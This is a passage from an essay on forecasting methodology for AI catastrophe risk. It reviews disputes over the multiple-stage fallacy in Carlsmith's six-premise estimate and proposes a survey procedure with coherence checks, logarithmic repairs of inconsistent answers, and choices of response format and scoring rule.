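Soares also objects to the appendix's positive version. It lists six ways to avoid catastrophe, any one of which is enough, so someone who gives each about 50% will put survival at 63 in 64. He argues that reversing the premises this way keeps the supposed bias in a different form, and that a better test would describe survival as something that also requires several things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% will put survival at 22.5%.

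Carlsmith accepts part of this in his replies, which appear alongside Soares's comments. He agrees that later stages should become more likely if the earlier ones happen, and mentions a fast takeoff in AI capabilities and general incompetence as possible common causes. He was also considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may often end in disempowerment. But he thinks that arguments differ in how many separate things they require. For example, the chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark attacks is tiny, and nobody should raise it to avoid a fallacy. He thinks an argument for AI catastrophe needs at least two or three separate claims.

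He also doubts that the six premises miss most of the risk. He argues that almost any story of AI catastrophe includes enormous damage, full disempowerment and the loss of humanity's potential. If scenarios outside the premises accounted for less than half the total risk, the total would be below about 10% on his original numbers.

Carlsmith replies to Soares's survival argument that humanity might survive even if one or more of the three conditions failed. If there were a 20% chance of survival in that case, the total probability of survival would be 38% instead of 22.5%. Estimating survival from a chain of conditions has the same weakness as estimating catastrophe that way, since both leave out other routes to the outcome.

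Lifland objects that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to imagine particular AI systems and ask whether these would disempower humanity. Lifland thinks readers should also ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody will deploy a system that would do so. The two questions can feel very different when there are many developers. If ten developers each independently had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 65%, but someone picturing a single careful company might answer 10%. Even someone who saw this problem might hesitate to give a premise a probability of 95% for fear of looking overconfident.

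Carlsmith replies to Lifland that the probability of a good future is too broad a question, because it brings in human misuse of AI, other catastrophes and merely mediocre futures. Lifland agrees that other catastrophes are outside the subject, but says that even a narrow estimate requires thinking about which states would be stable. This seems right, and a chain could include a premise about stability without covering the whole future. No product check would have revealed the problem, though, because Lifland's six answers multiply to exactly the overall figure Lifland gave. A badly chosen question can lower every answer without making any of them inconsistent.

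### Evidence of a downward bias

If the simplest version of Soares's charge were right and the number of stages largely determined the answer, products of six premises would cluster around 1.6%, but they don't. Of the 29 reviewers and superforecasters who gave all six probabilities, only four have products between 0.6% and 4%. The rest range from zero to 44%, and many of the superforecasters readily gave extremely low answers.

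A weaker bias could still matter. If each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities were a tenth below its correct value, the correct product would be 8.7% instead of 5.1%. If they were slightly too high instead, the correct product would be lower by a similar factor, so a long chain's sensitivity to small errors is not by itself a reason to think its product is too low.

The best evidence would come from direct estimates made before anyone multiplied the premise probabilities. Good Judgment came close to asking for this in its survey. It described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked the superforecasters whether their product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe in which all six premises were true, and if so, in which direction. Carlsmith does not report the answers in his summary of the results. They would have been hard to interpret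 anyway, because the superforecasters were told which bias to look for after they had answered the premises.

The probabilities that one reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, gave to the premises multiply to 0.4%. He was surprised by how small this was, having expected something "closer to a couple percent". He thought the number of premises might have pushed the result down, even if the argument does require many things to be true. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this possibility.

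The multiple-stage fallacy could explain Garfinkel's surprise, but a direct estimate that was too high would explain it just as well. The lung specialists also rated a combination well above the product of their own steps, and their chain of two steps was too short for the fallacy to be a plausible cause.

For flights or biopsies, outcomes could settle which it is. But Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability are often experts' best guesses. An analyst who finds a gap like Garfinkel's can at least ask what the direct estimate included. If it included a route to catastrophe that the premises leave out, or a common cause that makes the later premises more likely, that would be a reason to raise the product.

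### A newer chain

The same dispute has continued over more recent estimates. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave five ways in which humanity might avoid being killed or disempowered by misaligned AI. Harms quotes the probabilities:

| Way to avoid catastrophe, if the earlier ones fail | Probability | Risk that remains |
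|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and argued that he had not committed it, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe have failed. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply.

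Harms replies that intending to condition on the earlier stages does not guarantee doing it well. He objects in particular to judging each stage from a general sense of uncertainty. Someone using that method could divide the next century into years, give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each one, and get a 63% chance of extinction. The long chain makes the risk look too high because every added year is another opportunity for disaster. A long chain of things that must all go wrong for catastrophe to occur can instead make the risk look too low.

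Conditioning matters most in the second and third stages. If ordinary training has failed to make the systems safe, the problem is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, which is a reason to be less confident in better methods too. Yet both stages are given a 70% chance of success. The estimates can still be coherent, since the probability for better methods might have been higher before taking the failure of ordinary training into account. Lowering the third stage to 50% would raise the final risk from 2.6% to 4.3%.

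Harms also says the chain leaves out some routes to disaster, including gradual disempowerment as people lose out in competition with AI. Bentham's Bulldog counts deliberate misuse separately and gives it 8%, three times the risk from the five stages.

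## Running a new elicitation on AI catastrophe

Most of the published estimates are hard to check for coherence because the judges got their overall figure by multiplying the probabilities of their premises. A new survey could avoid this by asking for the overall figure first. The procedure proposed below combines steps that researchers have tried separately, mostly on other subjects, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

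1. Define the catastrophe and set a date.
2. Ask for a direct estimate before the judge sees any premises.
3. Show the premises and ask for the probability of each one, assuming that the earlier ones are true.
4. Ask separately for the probability of a catastrophe in which at least one premise is false.
5. After some unrelated questions, ask the judge to divide 100% among all the ways the chain can end.
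6. Do the same with a second list, which describes survival in as much detail as catastrophe.
7. Compare the answers, and record each gap in percentage points and as a ratio.
8. Show the judge the conflicts and invite changes to any of the answers.
9. Repair by calculation whatever the judge leaves unresolved.
10. Publish the first answers, the revised ones and the repaired ones.

With six premises and eight cases on the second list, each judge gives 23 probabilities. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) told superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question about AI risk. At that pace, 23 answers would take nearly eight hours. The lists should go faster because the judge will already have thought about the premises, but length is still a problem. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*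 notes that 51% of the experts in its 2022 tournament dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. That tournament lasted months, but an analyst with busy experts might still give the second list to only half of them.

### Fixing the outcome and the date

People who seem to disagree completely may be closer on a slightly different question. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, work together for eight weeks in 2023. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

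A judge who has a wider outcome in mind for the direct estimate than for the premises will produce a large gap between the two without being incoherent. The direct question and the end of the chain of premises should therefore describe the catastrophe in the same words and use the same date.

McCaslin and colleagues defined extinction caused by AI as the world's population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. This definition is precise, but it doesn't cover a future in which billions of people live permanently under AI systems they can't control, so a chain that ends in disempowerment needs a different one.

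If a premise depends on when a technology arrives, the analyst can ask the judge for dates, such as the years by which it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes this format as an alternative to dividing the possible values into fixed ranges and asking for the probability of each. Asking for dates also prevents the analyst's choice of ranges from influencing the answers.

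### From six premises to seven endings

A chain of six premises can end in seven ways. The first premise may be false, or the first may be true and the second false, and so on, up to the case where all six are true and the catastrophe happens. Exactly one of these must occur, so their probabilities should total 100%. If the premises have probabilities p₁ to p₆, then

P(premise k is the first to fail) = p₁ × … × p_(k−1) × (1 − p_k)

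P(no premise fails) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

Suppose a judge gives the same six answers as Carlsmith, and later divides 100% among the seven endings without looking back:

| First premise to fail | Probability implied by the chain | Judge's direct answer | Premise probability implied by the direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 35% | 30% | 70% |
| Strong incentives | 13% | 15% | 79% |
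| Safe systems much harder to build | 31.2% | 25% | 55% |
| Trillion-dollar failure | 7.3% | 10% | 67% |
| Disempowerment | 8.1% | 8% | 60% |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.3% | 2% | 83% |
| None, so the catastrophe happens | 5.1% | 10% | – |

The last column shows the probabilities of the premises implied by the direct answers. Those answers give 55% to futures in which the first two premises are true and 30% to futures in which the third is true as well, so the implied probability of the third premise, given the first two, is 30/55, or 55%. The judge had given it 40%. The fifth premise also rises, from 40% to 60%, and these two changes are enough to explain why the catastrophe is about twice as likely on the list. Comparing only the overall figures would have revealed the conflict, but not which premises to discuss.

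The list also contains no conditional probabilities. Some of the superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions seem to have ignored the "assuming that" in the later ones, and a list of complete futures makes that mistake harder. For this to work, each item has to describe the whole path, such as "Companies can build such systems and want to, but safe ones turn out to be easy enough to build" rather than "premise three fails".

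McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters for judgments about all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four of their questions, which they considered too laborious for their experts. Six premises would have 64 combinations, but an analyst who only wants to check the chain needs seven cases, because once one premise has failed, it doesn't matter whether the later ones would have been true.

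A catastrophe can still happen in the first six endings by a route that the chain leaves out, so the fourth step covers such routes. Judges should be asked for the probability that a premise is false *and* a catastrophe happens. Some will instead give the probability of a catastrophe *if* a premise is false, which is always at least as high.

### A second list, with survival in detail

The seven endings include only one catastrophe, so they may make catastrophe look less likely. Suppose the judge's real opinion is 5%, and that a fifth of every answer comes from a pull towards equal shares. On a list with two cases, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the judge would answer 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%. On the list of seven endings, the equal share is only 14.3%, and the answer would be about 7%. (For simplicity, this ignores catastrophes outside the chain.)

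A second list could give each side four cases:

| Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI systems seize power quickly | Nobody builds systems that could seize power |
| People lose control gradually | Developers build such systems and make them safe |
| People use AI to cause it deliberately | Unsafe systems do damage, but people contain them |
| It happens in any other way | It is avoided in any other way |

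The wording would need a rule for mixed cases, such as a deliberate attack that helps an AI system seize power. Under the same assumptions, the judge would give the four catastrophes a total of 14%. The two lists would differ by seven points even though the judge's opinion hadn't changed, and the analyst could use the difference to estimate the pull, as in the flight example.

Both lists can bias the answers. A list with more detail about catastrophe could lead people to raise their probabilities too far, as Tetlock's experts on Canada did after imagining ways the country might break up. A list with more detail about survival could hide a real danger. If the answers hardly change between the lists, the choice of list matters less.

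### A case with three premises

Suppose a judge directly estimates a 25% probability of an AI catastrophe by a certain date. The judge then assigns probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40% to the three premises in a chain leading to catastrophe, and 3% to a catastrophe by any other route. The three premises multiply to 12%, so the total should be 15%. If the 25% and the 3% are both right, the chain must account for 22%.

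The judge could remove the conflict by changing the premises, lowering the direct estimate to 15%, or raising the 3% to 13%. The last change would mean that almost 15% of the futures in which a premise fails still end in catastrophe (13/88), so the analyst should ask what happens in them. If the judge can describe a plausible route, such as a gradual loss of control without a dramatic failure, the chain was probably incomplete.

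If the judge has no view about which answer to change, the analyst can repair the chain on a logarithmic scale. Let J be the 22% that the direct estimate implies for the chain. The repair finds new values, marked with a prime, that minimize

(ln p₁′ − ln p₁)² + (ln p₂′ − ln p₂)² + (ln p₃′ − ln p₃)² + (ln J′ − ln J)²

while making the three premises multiply to J′. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the problem has the same form as the whole and its parts in the flight example, and the four answers share the gap equally. Each premise is multiplied by a factor k, and J is divided by it:

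k = (0.22 / 0.12)^(1/4) = 1.164

The premises become about 70%, 58% and 47%, and the chain's probability becomes 19%. Adding the 3% gives 22% for any AI catastrophe. (Treating the 25% and the 3% as separate answers, and letting both of them move, gives 21%.)

Other scales give noticeably different results:

| Repair, with the 3% fixed | Premises | Chain | Any AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, trusting the premises | 60%, 50%, 40% | 12% | 15% |
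| Least squares on probabilities | 62%, 52%, 43% | 14% | 17% |
| Least squares on log odds | 64%, 55%, 46% | 16% | 19% |
| Least squares on log probabilities | 70%, 58%, 47% | 19% | 22% |
| None, trusting the direct estimate | – | 22% | 25% |

The log repair is close to the direct estimate because it gives all four answers equal weight, and the combined error of three independent premises is larger than the error of one direct estimate. The effect grows with the number of premises. If six premises had multiplied to 12%, the same method would have put the chain at 20% instead of 19%. An analyst can therefore raise the result a little by splitting a premise in two, unless the weights account for the split.

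### What the log repair gives up

The log repair doesn't guarantee a lower total Brier score, as ordinary least squares does when all the answers are probabilities of plain events. If the first premise turns out to be false, for example, the analyst can score the judge's answers only for that premise and for the chain, because the conditions for the other two premises never arose. The judge's original answers of 60% and 22% then have a total Brier score of 0.41, while the repaired answers of 70% and 19% have a worse score of 0.52.

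The method can also produce impossible numbers. Premises of 96%, 50% and 25% multiply to 12% as well, and dividing the same gap equally would raise the first of them to 112%. The analyst has to add the constraint that no probability exceeds 100%. The premises then become 100%, 60% and 30%, and the chain becomes 18%. But the judge had given the first premise a 4% chance of being false, and the repair removes that doubt. Working in log odds avoids this, because no finite change in log odds can turn 96% into 100%.

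An answer of 0% can't be converted to either scale, because zero has no logarithm. Replacing it with a small number is arbitrary, since 0.1% and 0.0001% would lead to very different repairs. It is better to ask the judge for a figure such as "less than 1 in 10,000", and to leave the answer unrepaired if the judge insists on zero.

Despite these drawbacks, some kind of logarithmic scale seems necessary for very small risks, because ordinary least squares gives almost no weight to even a hundredfold disagreement. The log repair divides such a disagreement between the estimates, but there is no evidence that it makes estimates of catastrophe more accurate.

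### Percentages and odds

Gaps of that size occur, and the answer format can produce them. The best evidence comes from a public survey that accompanied the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 912 college graduates first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

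| Median estimate | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

The first estimate for AI is 600,000 times the second. But within each format the medians look sensible, since AI accounts for only part of the total risk. Either pair would have passed a coherence check that used a single format.

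The survey changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the examples or the "1 in X" format had the larger effect. The examples clearly mattered. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that when his team later removed the lowest example, several people chose the lowest number that remained. He thought they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may just have wanted to say that the risk is very low.

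The format could have had an effect too. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%". Someone who wants to express a mild worry would then need a smaller probability when giving odds than when giving a percentage. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by showing one group rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group only common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die.

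It isn't obvious which set of answers to believe. Karger mentions a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance of human extinction at "maybe like 15%". People who use percentages this way may well give more accurate answers if they are shown examples. Rodriguez first guessed that fewer than one in a million Americans die of a bee or wasp sting. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, and Karger put the answer at around 1 in 50,000. We can tell that her guess improved because we know how often people die of stings, but nobody knows whether an example about lightning moves an estimate of AI risk in the right direction.

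In 2024, Karger said that his team hadn't yet tried the comparison on experts or superforecasters. Both groups might be less easily swayed, since many of their members had thought about these risks before, but the effect was a factor of 600,000, so even a much weaker one would matter.

Calculation can't settle a conflict this large. For the two answers about AI, least squares gives the mean, 1%, while averaging on a log scale gives about 1 in 39,000. These results are too far apart for the analyst to publish either as the judge's opinion, so the analyst needs to find out what the judge meant.

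### Choosing the response scale

A questionnaire can avoid creating conflicts between a judge's answers. The judge should answer every question in the same format, because a chain in percentages and a direct estimate in odds might disagree only because their formats differ. A box that accepts any number and repeats it in another form ("0.5%, or 5 in 1,000") helps the judge notice a slip. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends using more than one format and advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. It is therefore better to compare 5 in 1,000 with 25 in 1,000 than 1 in 200 with 1 in 40.

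*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes the problems doctors had with several other formats when giving probabilities for a model of oesophageal cancer. When they had to mark all the conditional probabilities for one variable on a single line, they seemed tempted to space the marks attractively. They found it too hard to imagine 100 patients with a particular set of characteristics, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. Lotteries didn't help much, because they often involved situations that were rare or unethical. Imagining 100 worlds in which AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage would surely be harder, so a plain question in words with a box for each answer seems the safest choice.

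Splitting a catastrophe into premises makes its tiny probability easier to estimate. Six premises with probabilities of about 22% each multiply to roughly 1 in 10,000, and most people have more experience of a 22% chance. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends diagrams of conditional events partly for this reason. It also recommends that forecasters first practise on simulated worlds, with exercises on probabilities below 1% and on avoiding subadditivity. Practice should come well before the real questions, because the examples may otherwise act as anchors.

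With enough judges, the analyst can assign the format at random. If the gap between the chain and the direct estimate is similar in both groups, the format probably didn't cause it.

### Rewards when the outcome comes too late

Paying forecasters for accuracy encourages effort, but questions about 2100 resolve too late for payment. For questions that resolve sooner, the choice of scoring rule still matters. If an event has a 1% chance, saying 0.1% instead worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008. Saying 59% for an event with a 50% chance worsens it by 100 times as much. Under a logarithmic rule, the expected penalties for these two errors are nearly the same, 0.014 and 0.016. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore prefer logarithmic scoring for extreme risks.

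For distant outcomes they propose reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting the judgments of another group of skilled forecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a test in which 1,500 members of the public forecast questions that soon resolved. A third of the participants received no reward for accuracy, another third were paid for accuracy, and the rest were paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one.

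This method can conflict with a coherence check. Judges usually predict the other group's median, and the medians for the premises often don't multiply to the median for the whole chain. A judge who predicted every median perfectly would then give incoherent answers, and would earn less by correcting them. Having judges predict the other group's mean probability for each of the seven endings avoids this. If every member of that group gives probabilities that total 100%, the means also total 100%, so a judge can predict them without being incoherent. The analyst should still ask for the judge's own opinion separately and apply the coherence checks to that.

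Short-term questions can provide some real scores, but their answers are weak evidence about the final outcome. In the adversarial collaboration between worried participants and sceptics, one of the best questions that will resolve by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. McCaslin and colleagues measured how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction each question would remove on average. For their eight superforecasters, the best question they compared, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, would remove 6.3%.

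### What recent studies already check

Some of the proposed steps are already in use. McCaslin and colleagues first interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who gave a direct probability of extinction from AI before suggesting events that would change it. The team turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. In the main survey, eight superforecasters answered 13 questions, and 11 experts answered three or six each. Everyone again gave the direct estimate first.

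The survey then checked each set of answers automatically. If U is extinction and c is an earlier event, coherence requires

P(U) ≥ P(U given c) × P(c)

When a forecaster's answers broke this rule, the survey prompted them to revise, but only once per question. The researchers later contacted forecasters about any remaining conflicts. The rule limits the probability a forecaster can give to an event that would cause a large update. For example, a forecaster who thinks an event would make extinction 13.4 times as likely can't give that event more than about a 7.5% chance. That multiple was the superforecasters' average for one question about AI systems restricting people's rights.

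But the check finds only impossible combinations of answers. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%, the chance of an earlier event at 20%, and the risk of extinction if that event happens at 4%. These answers pass, because 20% of 4% is 0.8%, which is less than 1%. They also imply a 0.25% risk if the event doesn't happen, but the survey didn't include that question. If it had, and the forecaster had answered 0.9%, the total would have been about 1.5% instead of 1%. With the extra question, the check could test whether the two parts add up to the forecaster's overall estimate, not just whether one part exceeds it.

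Immediate prompts help people give better final answers, but unless researchers also keep the first answers, nobody can measure how large the conflicts were or whether the revisions went in one direction. The software can also fail. McCaslin and colleagues report that coding errors in an early version prevented some participants from reviewing their answers, so the team had to ask them to do it by hand.

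A coherence check also can't detect a question that measures the wrong thing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The first version reported experts' answers to one question as their probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description when the time came. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The three percentages total 100% on either reading, so they would have passed a coherence check. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the problem. A short pilot in which judges explain each question in their own words might have revealed it sooner.

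Discussion between judges is separate from consistency within one judge's answers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the tournament changed the other's views much in four months. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The difference between the groups halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Because the size of the change depends on the measure, the seventh step records both the difference and the ratio.

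### What to publish

The analyst should publish each judge's answers, not just the group's averages. McCaslin and colleagues warn that one of their diagrams combines group averages, so its probabilities don't reproduce the scores in their tables, which they calculated for each person first. With individual answers, readers can multiply each judge's chain of probabilities themselves and try other repairs.

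The record should also include the exact wording, the order of the questions, the response format and the judge's reason for each revision. In the case with three premises, it would list a direct estimate of 25%, 12% from the chain of premises, another 3% from outside the chain, and no revision after the judge saw the conflict. It would give the repaired probability of any AI catastrophe as a range from 17% to 22%, with the method used for each end. That range reflects only the choice of scale, with equal weights throughout, and the judge's real uncertainty is probably much wider.
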